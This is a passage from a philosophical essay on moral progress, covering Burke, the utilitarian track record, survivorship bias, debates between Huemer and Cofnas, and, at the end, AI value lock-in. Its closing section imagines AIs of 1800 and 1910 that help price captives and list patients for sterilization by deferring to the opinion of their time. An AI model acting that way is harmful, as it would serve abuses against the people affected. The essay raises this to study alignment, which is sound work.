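Tradition has killed people on a comparable scale, usually more slowly. European courts executed about 45,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750, more than twice as many as French courts condemned during the Terror. Slave traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the way. Sen credited India's free press with preventing famine, but he also calculated that ordinary hunger and disease in India killed as many extra people about every eight years as China's famine had. People notice a three-year famine, but they may take the same number of deaths for granted when they are spread over more years.

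Defenders of old practices have often predicted that reform would bring ruin. Liverpool merchants said their port could not survive without the slave trade, but the town's population grew by half between 1801 and 1821. Jamaican planters were more accurate, since sugar production fell by about half after emancipation, which ruined many of them but not the people they had owned. Opponents of women's suffrage expected women to neglect their families if they took up politics. The economist Grant Miller found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15% after American states gave women the vote, apparently because politicians competed for women's support by spending more on public health. Devlin's fear that tolerating homosexuality would weaken society also proved wrong.

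Emancipation, women's suffrage and the repeal of sodomy laws, which did not bring the predicted disasters, all took away a power that some people had held over others. Collectivization and forced sterilization gave officials new power over people who could not refuse. This difference seems to predict disaster better than whether the reformers argued from abstract principles, since reformers of both kinds did. It is an imperfect guide. Ending slavery in the United States took a war that killed about 700,000 people, though slaveholders began it. Historians may also have forgotten some harmless experiments in planning and some harmful acts of liberation.

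### Burke as a reformer

Burke's own career suggests how well his approach works. From 1788 he led the prosecution of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the East India Company, for corruption and cruelty. Literature in Context's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* treats the prosecution as one of several cases in which he defended people whom distant rulers ignored. Hastings argued that rulers in Asia had always held arbitrary power. Burke called this "geographical morality" and insisted that right and wrong were the same everywhere. So he too appealed to a universal principle when custom gave the victims no protection. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Even so, Burke saw the Company's abuses more clearly than John Stuart Mill, a moral theorist who earned a salary from the Company.

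In April 1780 a London court sentenced Theodosius Reade, a plasterer, and William Smith, a coachman, to an hour in the pillory for sodomy. The crowd attacked them so violently that Smith died. The next day Burke told the Commons that the pillory should be abolished, because the mob had inflicted more than the lawful sentence. According to the LGBT History Project's *Burke proposes abolition of pillory* (2012), newspapers mocked him for seeking "mercy for sodomites" and said that every man applauded the crowd. He obtained a pension for Smith's widow, but Parliament kept the pillory for most offences until 1816.

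Such violence was customary. Bartlett (1997), in *Sodomites in the Pillory in Eighteenth-Century London*, finds that at least two other men convicted of sodomy had died in the pillory, in 1743 and 1763. Officers sometimes let women stand closest, and in 1810 butchers supplied the crowd with tubs of blood and offal to throw. Bentham thought Parliament should legalize sodomy and had a much better argument than Burke's, but he did not publish it. Burke did not ask for legalization, but he spoke in public and was abused for it.

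Burke's plan for slavery is harder to defend. In 1780, before there was a national abolition campaign, he drafted a code to regulate the slave trade and slavery until both could end. It would have allowed a ship to carry one adult captive for every ton and a half it measured. The *Brookes*, the ship in the abolitionists' diagram, measured 297 tons and once carried more than 600 people; Burke's rule would have allowed 198 adults. Inspectors in Africa would have had to reject anyone who appeared to have been kidnapped. *Edmund Burke*, an introduction to the code, notes that Burke supported Wilberforce's motions for total abolition in 1789 and 1791. When gradualists prevailed in 1792, he sent the code to their leader, the home secretary Henry Dundas.

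Many abolitionists relied on the principle that planters would treat slaves better once they could not buy replacements. Burke doubted this "abstract principle" in the covering letter printed with his *Sketch of the Negro Code*, and he was largely right. After Parliament banned the slave trade, the number of slaves in the British Caribbean fell by more than a tenth before emancipation, mainly because deaths exceeded births. Burke also feared that smugglers would replace legal traders. They did in Brazil, but much less in the British colonies, where the navy and a register of slaves made smuggling difficult.

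The code was the kind of scheme Burke usually distrusted. It would have placed governors, schoolmasters and carpenters along the coast of Africa to civilize the inhabitants. He told Dundas that its value lay in the "mutual dependency of parts", and that slaves could do nothing for themselves, so "every thing must be the creature of power." Cugoano, a former slave, was a counterexample to this claim about slaves. The plan was never tested because, as Smith notes in *Edmund Burke's Negro Code*, nobody introduced it in Parliament.

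### Gradual and reversible reforms

Even so, there is still a case for trying reforms on a small scale first. Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of bringing a country a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a loss of 20. If the government introduces it everywhere at once, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the government first tries it on a tenth of the population and extends it only if it works, the loss from failure is 2 instead of 20, and the expected result rises to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. This answers Broad, because a trial can be worthwhile even if unforeseen effects are not mostly bad. Swiss cantons that let women vote before the rest of the country did provided such a trial. Mao, by contrast, imposed communes on almost the whole countryside within months and punished the people who reported the results.

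The calculation assumes that the government can undo the reform and that waiting does no harm. The first assumption was false for sterilization, since nobody could give Carrie Buck back the children she might have had. Gradual abolition shows the harm that waiting can do. In 1792 the Commons voted by 193 to 125 to add the word "gradually" to Wilberforce's motion, at Dundas's suggestion, and British ships carried more than half a million Africans across the Atlantic between that vote and the ban of 1807. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls Dundas a "great delayer" of abolition, while Dundas's defenders think the Lords would have rejected an immediate ban anyway.

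In *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807), Wilberforce answered Burke's plan and argued for immediate abolition. The case for reversible reform supported him on the slave trade, because Parliament could have lifted a ban that proved disastrous, but nobody could bring back the captives who died at sea while Parliament waited.

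## Do we credit reformers only because the winners are remembered?

Utilitarians often cite their predecessors' record as a reason to take the theory seriously. Peter Singer told an interviewer that Bentham and later utilitarians opposed slavery and cruelty to animals, and supported gay people's rights "long before anybody else dared to even talk about that." Pinker (2018) writes in *Enlightenment Now* that the arguments of Beccaria, Bentham and Mill against slavery, sadistic punishment and the subordination of women "carried the day." William MacAskill and his co-authors are more cautious in *Introduction to Utilitarianism*. They accept that history cannot directly show which theory is correct, and that Mill shared the colonialist attitudes of his time. But they think utilitarian reasoning helped these men escape many prejudices and could help us do the same.

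Singer and Pinker both overstate the case. The Germantown Quakers condemned slavery sixty years before Bentham was born, and Parliament legalized sex between men before anyone had published Bentham's main essay on it.

MacAskill has also compared a moral theory's bold claims to a scientific theory's predictions. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast he contrasted Bentham's and Mill's support for women's suffrage with Kant's opposition to masturbation, organ donation and even giving away one's hair. Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019) explains why being early should matter. A philosopher today who noticed that her theory denied women the vote would change the theory. In 1789 philosophers were tempted to do the opposite, so a theory that supported women's suffrage then had probably not been adjusted to fit prevailing opinion. The philosopher Julia Markovits, who isn't a utilitarian,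 thinks Bentham's record counts heavily in favour of utilitarianism.

Another possible explanation for the record is that utilitarians are right to reject arbitrary distinctions between groups of people and wrong about nearly everything else. That would explain Bentham's views on women, but not his opposition to the death penalty. Vacchablogga also objects that MacAskill compares Bentham's and Mill's best claims with Kant's worst. Someone who wanted the opposite result could compare Kant's late attack on colonialism with Mill's career in the East India Company, and cite Hermann Cohen, a German Kantian who argued publicly for universal suffrage and workers' right to organize.

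### What people forget

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by its remembered successes when its failures have been forgotten. In an invented example, reformers propose 100 moral reforms, and later generations accept 20 of them. People remember 90% of the accepted proposals and 10% of the rejected ones, so they remember 18 successes and 8 failures. The reformers seem to have been right 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

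This bias makes all reformers look better, so it can't by itself explain why utilitarians look better than Kantians. But people may remember one school's failures more than another's. Scholars have spent decades searching Kant's lectures for offensive remarks. If people remembered half of the Kantians' rejected proposals instead of a tenth, they would recall 18 successes and 40 failures, so the same record would look only 31% successful.

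National alcohol prohibition is the best-known cause that reformers won and later opinion rejected. In 1919 the United States amended its constitution to ban the making and sale of alcoholic drinks, and 46 of the 48 states ratified the amendment. Many of the campaigners, such as Frances Willard, had also worked for women's suffrage. Drinking fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, smugglers grew rich, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Mill had opposed prohibition in *On Liberty* in 1859, when British campaigners wanted to copy Maine's ban. Lists of utilitarian successes rarely mention his opposition, so a full count would not always make utilitarians look worse. Later opinion may also be wrong, since alcohol still kills more than two million people a year.

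William Wilberforce is famous for opposing the slave trade. He took up that cause in 1787, and in the same year he founded a society to suppress vice. In 1797 the society prosecuted a poor bookseller for publishing Thomas Paine's attack on the Bible. Many reformers supported eugenics, which their admirers also seldom mention.

### The utilitarian who opposed Mill

James Fitzjames Stephen's grandfather campaigned against slavery, and his father drafted the law that ended it in most of the British Empire. Stephen served in the government of India from 1869 and later became a judge. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) he attacked Mill's views on liberty and on women. His modern editor, Stuart Warner, traces his utilitarianism to Bentham and describes it as a habit of weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each course of action rather than a technical doctrine.

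Stephen thought Mill's harm principle was too simple. He would have judged any coercion by whether its aim was good, whether it would work, and whether the aim was worth the harm it did. He thought this test usually favoured privacy, and compared regulating family life by law to pulling an eyelash out of a man's eye with tongs. But he saw nothing wrong in principle with coercing people for their own good, and he thought most people behaved well only because they feared their neighbours' disapproval.

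On women, Stephen first denied that equality is just in itself, arguing that a just law is an expedient one and that laws should fit the society they govern. He thought men were stronger than women in body, intellect and character. If the law treated husband and wife as equals, he reasoned, either could end the marriage at will, as business partners can. Wives would suffer most, he thought, because they gave up other careers to marry, were closer to the children, and lost their attractiveness sooner. He therefore held that marriage had to be permanent. But somebody then had to decide where the family lived and whether to send a son to college, and he thought no court could settle such questions. He concluded that the wife should obey, just as a ship's lieutenant obeys his captain even if he is the better seaman.

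This is a utilitarian argument at every step, and it was reasonable in 1873 to worry about abandoned wives with no income. The weakest step is the last, where Stephen gives the husband command because "no one proposes to give it to the wife." He also ignores couples who share decisions or take turns. Later evidence also counts against his prediction about divorce. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence and women's suicides fell after American states began to let either spouse end a marriage.

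In 1873 The Spectator placed Stephen in Bentham's school, but complained that he wanted to promote his own ideal of happiness rather than whatever made people happiest. That is a fair reason not to count him as a utilitarian, provided the same rule applies to Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others whatever their amount. Sidgwick, the most careful utilitarian of the period, reviewed Stephen's book that year and found a good deal of wilful paradox in it. But he thought Stephen had the right arguments against *On Liberty*, where Mill had tried to lay down absolute rules that a utilitarian method cannot support. Stephen may have been the more faithful utilitarian on liberty, though later opinion has mostly sided with Mill.

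Stephen was not the only one. James Mill had used the greatest-happiness principle to defend denying women the vote. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that it might justify the privileges of men and aristocrats, who he thought had a greater capacity for happiness. If utilitarians are famous partly because their conclusions won, their fame cannot be evidence that the theory leads to winning conclusions.

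### Three men from one country

The usual list of early utilitarians is Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick. Three people are too few to show a pattern, and these three did not reach their views independently. James Mill and Bentham educated the younger Mill to carry on their work, so his agreement with Bentham is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

All three also lived in a country with many reformers who weren't utilitarians. Bathsua Makin argued for women's education in 1673. The philosopher Anne Conway, who died in 1679, wrote that animals have knowledge and love. From the 1810s, the Quaker Elizabeth Fry worked to improve conditions for women in prison, and in the 1840s another Quaker, Anne Knight, campaigned for women's suffrage. The women's movement in Germany started later and borrowed partly from British writers, including Bentham and Mill. Perhaps Kant would have held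 better views if he had grown up in London. But culture cannot explain everything, because Stephen grew up in London, and Kant's friend Hippel, who lived in Königsberg, argued for women's emancipation.

People also find reasons for views they already hold. Bentham remembered becoming aware of the position of women when he was eleven, long before he had a theory, and he may have worked out the utilitarian argument afterwards. His essay on homosexuality is better evidence that the theory changed his mind, or at least kept him from agreeing with everyone else. Finding a good reason for the harsh laws would have been much safer for him. Still, he might have started looking for a reason because he already doubted there was one.

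### What the record can still do

Arguing that utilitarianism is true because it has had good results is circular, since only a consequentialist thinks that results settle the matter. But it is fair to cite the historical record against critics who say that utilitarianism defeats itself because people who feel free to break ordinary moral rules will do more harm than good. These critics already judge the theory by its results, and early utilitarians such as Bentham opposed several harmful practices that most people accepted. The record also counts against the idea that utilitarians are cold. It doesn't answer people who think that some acts, such as torturing one person to save a hundred, are wrong even when they prevent greater harm.

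Some critics add Machiavelli and Mao Zedong to the record, because both thought that good ends could justify terrible means. This is unfair as an objection to Bentham's theory, because neither man argued for counting everyone's well-being equally, and the young Mao read Friedrich Paulsen, whom reference works often class as a neo-Kantian. Sam Bankman-Fried is a better example. He called himself a utilitarian and made billions in cryptocurrency, partly, he said, to give the money away. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding his customers. His case is only weak evidence about utilitarianism, but a record that includes Bentham's unpublished essays should include it too.

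### What common sense rejected

Commonsense morality, by contrast, gets too little credit. Most people know that ordinary people once accepted slavery and the burning of heretics, but few remember the bad ideas they refused to adopt. Plato wanted his rulers' children taken from their parents at birth and raised in common. Bentham thought that tattooing everyone's name on their wrist, as many English sailors did, would help prevent crime. Nobody carried out either proposal, so neither caused a scandal for historians to write about.

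In the invented example, someone who opposed all 100 reforms when they were first proposed would have been right 80 times, judged by later opinion. This does not make her a better guide than the reformers, because some reforms matter more than others. If one of the 20 she was wrong to oppose was the abolition of slavery, it could easily matter more than the 80 bad ideas she helped to stop. But the example does show that we cannot use a list of past atrocities to work out how often common sense is wrong.

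### A fair test

To run a fair test, researchers would have to choose the theorists before looking at how their views turned out. They could take everyone who published a book on ethics in Britain between 1750 and 1900, including those nobody reads now, and decide in advance who counts as a utilitarian. They would then record every position these authors took on a public question, including positions that later opinion rejected. The comparison group would be people of similar education from the same country, such as clergymen, lawyers and MPs, whose sermons and votes survive. Otherwise the researchers might credit a theory for views that came from a university education.

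Recording the positions would be hard. Bentham privately supported votes for women but publicly called them premature. Rudan's *Social order, cooperation, and the way out* describes how one scholar called Bentham the "father of feminism" while Terence Ball thought his reputation as a feminist was almost wholly undeserved. It would help if several people classified each passage without knowing who had written it. If utilitarians were right 60% of the time and their contemporaries 50%, the researchers would need nearly 400 positions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more in practice, because one author's opinions tend to be correlated.

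Nobody seems to have carried out such a test. The nearest studies compare professional philosophers with other academics, and most measure conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2009), in *Do Ethicists and Political Philosophers Vote More Often Than Other Professors?*, compared voting records over eight years and found that ethicists voted no more often than other philosophers. In a later survey by the same researchers, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Philosophers depart from common opinion about meat, but it is too early to tell whether they are ahead of it.

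Nearly everyone now agrees that German professors who supported Hitler were wrong. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis*, uses George Leaman's complete list of German philosophy professors rather than relying on famous examples such as Martin Heidegger. Of the 179 who had qualified for a professorship by 1932, 58 (32%) joined the Nazi Party or its paramilitary forces, compared with an estimated 21 to 25% of all German professors. They were not forced to join, since about a third of the non-Jewish philosophers stayed out without serious punishment. In 1935 the editor of *Kant-Studien*, a leading philosophy journal, pledged it to the new Reich in the "true spirit of Kantian philosophy."

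Schwitzgebel does not conclude that philosophers were worse than other professors, because they may have been under more pressure and the figures for the two groups are not strictly comparable. *Who were the professional philosophers in Nazi Germany* (2010) also objects that counting only people with the formal qualification leaves out Paul Tillich, who had a doctorate in philosophy and was among the first academics the Nazis dismissed. The Nazis dismissed, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished 47 of the philosophers on the list, some for their politics and others for having Jewish relatives. Philosophers may therefore have both joined the Nazis and resisted them more often than other professors did, but Schwitzgebel knows of no figures for resistance in other subjects.

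## Can we judge past morality without assuming that ours is right?

According to the circularity objection, if "moral progress" means movement towards our own views, then history has progressed by definition, and people in every other age could have said the same. A bishop in 1250, for example, could have described the change from pagan sacrifice to a Europe that burned heretics as moral progress.

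Even random change would look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose a society has views on 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and in each generation every view has a 5% chance of flipping for no reason. Someone looking back *k* generations can expect to agree with a share of

½(1 + 0.9ᵏ)

of what people then believed. That is about 56% for twenty generations back, 67% for ten, 80% for five and 95% for one. She would see a steady climb towards the truth, and so would a historian in any other generation, though her "truth" would be different.

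Karnofsky answers that he never meant to count a change as progress just because it came later. He asks readers to think of particular changes, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, that they would endorse on the basis of better knowledge and reasoning. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective but which a person can still want to improve. By this standard, readers could decide that some recent changes were for the worse. But they still have to judge which changes were improvements, and they learned how to judge from the society that made those changes.

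Judging past morality is easier if we make narrower claims. Dale Jamieson, who gives a qualified yes in *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002), points out in a note that we may know A is better than B without knowing how either compares with C. So someone can call the end of slavery progress without ranking whole centuries. Jamieson adds that if equality were the only criterion, morality might have declined since people were hunter-gatherers.

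### Can common sense convict itself?

The objection also creates a dilemma for anyone who attacks commonsense morality by citing its record. We are sure that people were wrong to accept slavery largely because almost everyone around us finds it abhorrent, so we are relying on the common sense of our own time. If common sense is untrustworthy, the critic needs some other reason to believe that accepting slavery was wrong.

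Part of the attack on commonsense morality survives even if we don't assume that our own morality is right. If a witness says on Monday that a car was red and on Tuesday that it was blue, the court can know that at least one statement is mistaken without having seen the car. Similarly, commonsense morality accepted slavery in 1700 and condemns it now, so unless right and wrong change with opinion, most people were badly mistaken then or are badly mistaken now. Evan Williams's inductive argument that we are probably committing some great wrong requires little more than this.

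Praise for reformers is harder to defend without assuming that our own morality is right. To say that Bentham was right about homosexuality, and not merely that he disagreed with his neighbours, we have to know whether his view or theirs was true.

People often use a source of belief to correct its own errors. A stick half under water looks bent, and we learn that it is straight partly by looking at it from other angles, but nobody concludes that eyesight is worthless. The philosopher Michael Huemer gives another example in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old could not explain how anyone worked it out. They trust the experts of their own society, which would have given them false beliefs in almost any earlier society. Huemer thinks they still know the Earth's age, because today's experts have a reliable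 method.

So the dilemma does not defeat the track-record argument, but it shows that the argument still needs some reason to think that present opinion about slavery came about in a better way than past opinion did. That reason can't just be that we share the present opinion.

### The narrowing circle

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the usual story of an expanding moral circle omits everyone who has been pushed out of it. The Greek gods owned treasure and slaves, and cities took their wishes seriously. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met Pan on the road and passed on the god's complaint that Athens was neglecting him, after which the Athenians made amends. In modern Iceland, people may delay a building project for the sake of the elves, but then they build it anyway. The dead have lost standing too. Greek and Roman families kept land partly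 because their ancestors' tombs were on it, whereas later Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint.

We do not count any of this as contraction, because we think that gods do not exist and that the dead cannot care how we treat them. Gwern objects that this reasoning guarantees that we will find progress, since we count it as progress when the circle grows and deny that there was anyone to exclude when it shrinks. Abortion is a current example. Someone who believes that a fetus is a person will count tens of millions of deaths a year against the gains of recent centuries, while someone who does not will see no contraction.

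Gwern quotes the best reply, from C. S. Lewis. He argued that people made no moral advance when they stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in them, just as a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks there are no mice. Likewise, a family that stops leaving food for its ancestors because it thinks they are gone has not become callous. This reply works well for gods, but it also implies that some expansions of the moral circle are not moral advances. A woman who starts to care about lobsters when she learns that they may feel pain, for example, has also changed her mind about a fact. The reply works less well for the dead, since everybody agrees that they existed and wanted things.

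The philosopher Rafael Ruiz accepts that the circle has narrowed in places but doesn't think this is always bad. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), he argues that people can extend concern too far, to things with no welfare or interests, and that giving less weight to sacred objects or to the nation may be progress. He also separates the circle's width (who counts) from its depth (how much they count). Few societies gave women no more standing than a rock, so progress for women was mostly in depth. Other improvements have little to do with who counts, such as no longer treating interracial relationships as wrong, or understanding consent more clearly. If defenders of the expanding circle stretch the phrase to cover all these cases, it becomes another name for moral progress and explains nothing. Buchanan and Powell also think there are several irreducible kinds of progress, and they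 warn against making a fixed list of them because people are often wrong about what morality requires.

Ruiz's account is more accurate than the simple story, but it is still circular. To know whether a contraction was progress, we have to know which beings have interests that matter, and the people who fed their ancestors would dispute our answer.

Psychologists have tried to measure the moral circle directly. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) used a computer model that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The study covered 84 words, 14 each for family, allies, marginalized people, outsiders, animals and the environment. For every decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, it calculated how close each word was to words such as "compassion" and "help",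 and subtracted its closeness to words such as "neglect" and "apathy". If "sister" had an average similarity of 0.30 to the first set and 0.18 to the second, its raw score would be 0.12.

The scores rose modestly over time, and faster for marginalized people than for family and allies. By the end, the language about marginalized people was indistinguishable from the language about allies. The trend held when Leach and colleagues allowed for a general increase in cheerful language, and when they repeated the analysis on fiction and on a separate collection of American texts. They concede that they studied only English and that such scores match surveys of people's beliefs rather loosely over time. The measure also can't distinguish a Victorian who wanted to help paupers by sending them to the workhouse from one who respected them, because both would have used the same words. The 84 words include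 none for gods, ancestors or fetuses, so the study could not have detected the narrowing that Gwern describes.

### Five tests

Even a perfect measure of people's concern would show only that it had shifted, not that it should have. Writers on moral progress have suggested several ways to assess a change without simply consulting present opinion. These methods all rely on some standard, such as the rule that a judge should not profit from his own verdict. But people in the past accepted such standards too. Late Roman law, for example, forbade anyone to judge his own case.

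Slavery is the easy case to try them on, and what we owe the dead is a harder one. In 1379 William of Wykeham, the bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its priests would pray for his soul for ever. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who writes that it now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for Wykeham. Hardly anyone today thinks this is a serious wrong, though Wykeham would have been horrified.

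**Did people change their minds because they corrected a factual error?** Defenders of slavery said that Africans could not reason and that slaves were happier than free workers. These claims were false, and anyone could check them without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. But correcting them was not enough, since Roman jurists accepted slavery while admitting that it was contrary to natural law. Wykeham's error, if it was one, was believing that prayers could shorten his time in purgatory. Someone who rejects that belief has no reason to pray for his benefit, but might still think that a college that took his money should keep its promise.

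**Does the new view follow from principles that people already held?** In 1780 an enslaved woman known as Bett heard someone read out the new constitution of Massachusetts, which declared that "All men are born free and equal." She sued for her freedom, won, and took the name Elizabeth Freeman. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, suspects that she won because abolitionism was already strong in the state. Even if he is right, her inference was no worse for it. But this test only counts against people who professed the principle, and a Roman who never said that all men were equal did not contradict himself by accepting slavery.

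A useful test should be able to reveal faults in present morality as well as past morality, and this one counts against us in how we treat the dead. We think people should keep their promises and courts should enforce wills, yet the fellows of New College have mostly stopped doing what they were endowed to do. Even Dawkins, an atheist, admits to "a twinge of guilt" about this.

**Does the view survive once we discount the people who profit from it?** Mill asked whether those judging a view had been improperly influenced, and Elizabeth Anderson has made a similar point about power. Slavery does badly on this test because its firmest defenders lived off it. But slaves also had a stake in the question. If we discount both groups, we are left with bystanders, who condemned slavery in 1792 but had raised little objection to it in 1600, even though they had no more to gain from it then. Removing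 bias therefore cannot fully explain why opinion changed.

The living have an obvious motive to forget the dead, who cannot object. Peter Thellusson left a fortune to accumulate for his descendants, and the lawsuit over his will gave work to more than a hundred lawyers over 62 years. But some people also profited from the older view, since priests and chaplains earned a living from prayers for the dead.

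One test is to ask people who have lived under both arrangements which they prefer. Former slaves very rarely asked to return to slavery. But many former slaveholders, who had also lived under both, wanted slavery restored, so the test works only if we ask people who know what it is like to be at the bottom. Even that is not quite enough, since the Earl of Inchiquin, who had once been a slave, later governed Jamaica, a slave colony.

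This test can also give answers that make modern readers uncomfortable. Cofnas quotes an Auyana man from New Guinea who said that life was better since the Australian colonial government came, because he could now leave his house in the morning "without fear of being shot." He was comparing colonial rule with constant feuding, not with independence, but his testimony is still evidence that outsiders had improved something. The test cannot be applied to the dead, so when people move from a village with ancestral shrines to a city without them, we can ask only the people who moved and not their ancestors.

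**Do societies that make a moral change ever reverse it?** Every state has now outlawed slavery, and few have legalized it again. Napoleon restored it in some French colonies in 1802, and the Islamic State openly defended enslaving Yazidi women in 2014. Gwern argues that liberal democracy follows the same pattern, with many countries adopting it and few abandoning it, and cites Tunisia and Egypt after the Arab Spring. The Egyptian army has since overthrown an elected president, and Tunisia's president has suspended its parliament, so the move to democracy is less permanent than it looked.

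A change can also be permanent without being good. Farming societies replaced almost all the foragers they met because they could feed armies, although Cofnas argues that the average early farmer was probably worse off in many ways. Care for the dead has declined in many rich countries, but it has sometimes come back. Officials in Mao's China suppressed traditional rites at family graves, but in 2008 the government made the tomb-sweeping festival a public holiday.

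Slavery therefore fails all five tests, at least if we are careful about whom we ask, and we can apply the tests without assuming that slavery is wrong. That gives us a much better reason to condemn it than our own disapproval. Our neglect of the dead does well on the first test and badly on the second, and its results on the rest are unclear. When the results are this mixed, we have little reason to be confident that we have improved on the fourteenth century.

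### Does convergence show that liberal values are true?

Huemer thinks history contains evidence that doesn't assume our own morality is right. Over the past few centuries, opinion on slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and colonial rule has moved toward what he calls liberalism: recognizing people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence. He argues that this cannot be a random walk, because the changes fit a single coherent outlook, have continued for centuries and have affected nearly every society. Genes change far too slowly to explain shifts such as the decline of American racism in the 1960s.

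His explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people can slowly work this out. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of the errors around them. Their views are seldom far ahead of their time, which is why Locke wanted to tolerate other religions but not atheists. Because these people tend to be thoughtful, they argue better than their opponents and often hold influential positions. They move society a little closer to liberalism, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. In this account, the injustice of a practice makes its abolition predictable without causing it, provided that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and that people tend to abolish what they think is unjust.

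Cofnas replies that self-interest and empathy can explain the same trend without any moral facts. Most people have always disliked being bullied. Nomadic foragers band together to stop any man from dominating the others, so modern equality is partly a return to a very old way of living. Kings and armies made resistance harder for several thousand years, but majorities have usually demanded better treatment when they could. One group's success also encourages others. The American colonists fought for their own liberty and left slavery in place, and slaves then demanded liberty for themselves. If the colonists had been responding to a moral truth about all human beings, it is odd that they applied it only to themselves.

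Empathy explains why people sometimes help those who cannot threaten them. Cofnas argues that as governments got better at keeping the peace, people saw less violence and became more sensitive to it. He thinks empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors' relatives and allies, so it gives us no access to objective moral truth. He concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side. Hopster (2019) goes further in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, arguing that the history fits anti-realism, the denial of objective moral facts, better than it fits Huemer's view. Countries that trade with one another and lived through the same world wars might well come to share a morality, whatever its content.

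Cofnas has the stronger argument here, because we already know that the causes he cites exist. Huemer's argument is also circular, because he defined liberalism after seeing which values had won. A monk in 1400 could have argued for Christianity in a similar way, since one European people after another had adopted it over a thousand years, few had gone back, and its doctrines formed a coherent whole. Huemer would presumably answer that kings and armies spread Christianity, but force also helped to spread abolition, through the British navy.

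People could still believe in moral progress if this argument failed. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), is an anti-realist who thinks societies nevertheless tend to improve, because they store what they have learned in institutions and pass it on. He also rejects Huemer's starting point. He thinks there was never much moral disagreement for societies to converge from, since people in all cultures and periods have shared the same basic values. Slaveholders and abolitionists may both have valued fairness, but they disagreed about who was entitled to it. Sauer compares moral norms to a car's headlights, which show only a short stretch of road but are enough for the whole trip. This is encouraging if the car is on the right road, but the driver cannot use the headlights to check whether it is.

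### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that our morality is right. In essays such as "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), he argues that cultures, like species, stay healthy only if there are many and the unfit ones fail. For most of history the world had thousands of small peasant cultures, each close to famine or conquest, and a group with harmful customs soon suffered for them. Today a few huge cultures share most of their values, and they are so rich that a bad custom may bring no penalty for generations. Meanwhile, activists change customs faster than ever. Hanson infers that many recent moral changes are drift, which people mistake for progress because they have absorbed the new values.

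Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. More than half of all countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population steady. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is a third smaller than the one before, and after four generations it is about a fifth of the original size. Hanson expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace everyone else and bring their own values with them.

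Like Hayek, Hanson has to explain slavery and conquest, wicked customs that survived thousands of years of selection. His argument therefore gives us no reason to think that older values were better, but it removes one reason for trusting new ones, since few of them have been tested by selection. Abolition looks safer than most recent changes by his standard, because Britain and the northern United States went on growing richer and more powerful without slaves. It is less clear that he can blame low birth rates on moral reform, since women have far fewer legal rights in Iran than in Sweden, yet both countries have too few births to replace their populations.

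## Should an AI defer to the moral opinion of its time?

If engineers in 1800 had trained an AI to follow prevailing moral opinion, in Charleston or Kingston it would have priced captives, helped owners trace runaways, and quoted Leviticus to anyone who had doubts about slavery. Most of its users would have thought it had good values. Soares (2022) makes a similar point in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asking readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place two thousand years ago.

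What an AI would have supported by deferring to the opinion of its time depends largely on whose opinion it followed. In Manchester it might have helped draft a petition against slavery. About nine in ten people in Jamaica in 1800 were slaves, so an AI that gave everyone on the island an equal say would have found a large majority against the way planters ran it. An AI in Kingston would have served slavery only if its builders took "prevailing opinion" to mean the opinion of the people who wrote the newspapers, sermons and laws.

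Now suppose that engineers in 1910 knew this history and trained their AI to ignore popular prejudice and follow what was then considered the most advanced moral science, which included eugenics. This AI would have listed patients for surgeons to sterilize, and told families who objected that they were being sentimental.

Neither AI thought for itself. The second deferred to experts, so its case does not show that an AI should avoid thinking for itself. The mathematician G. H. Hardy had published the necessary algebra in 1908, and an AI that checked the experts' claims could have worked out how little sterilization would achieve. It might then have advised the surgeons to stop, or to sterilize healthy carriers as well. Its choice would have depended on what it thought a state may do to people, which it could not have worked out from the algebra.

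### How AI could make lock-in worse

Value lock-in means fixing one period's moral views so firmly that they become very hard to correct later. Slavery lasted for thousands of years without AI to protect it, but slaveholders never fully stopped slaves from running away or Quakers from objecting.

An AI could make objections rarer just by agreeing with most people. Suppose that 90% of people accept a practice and 10% object to it. If everyone asks a neighbour for advice, one person in ten hears the objection, but nobody hears it if everyone asks an AI that gives the majority's answer. The AI's answers also become part of the text that later AIs learn from. If half of all new writing comes from the AI, and people's own writing reflects what they have recently read, the share of writing that contains the objection halves each round, falling from 10% to about 0.3% after five rounds. The real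 decline would be slower, because some people object to things that nobody around them has questioned.

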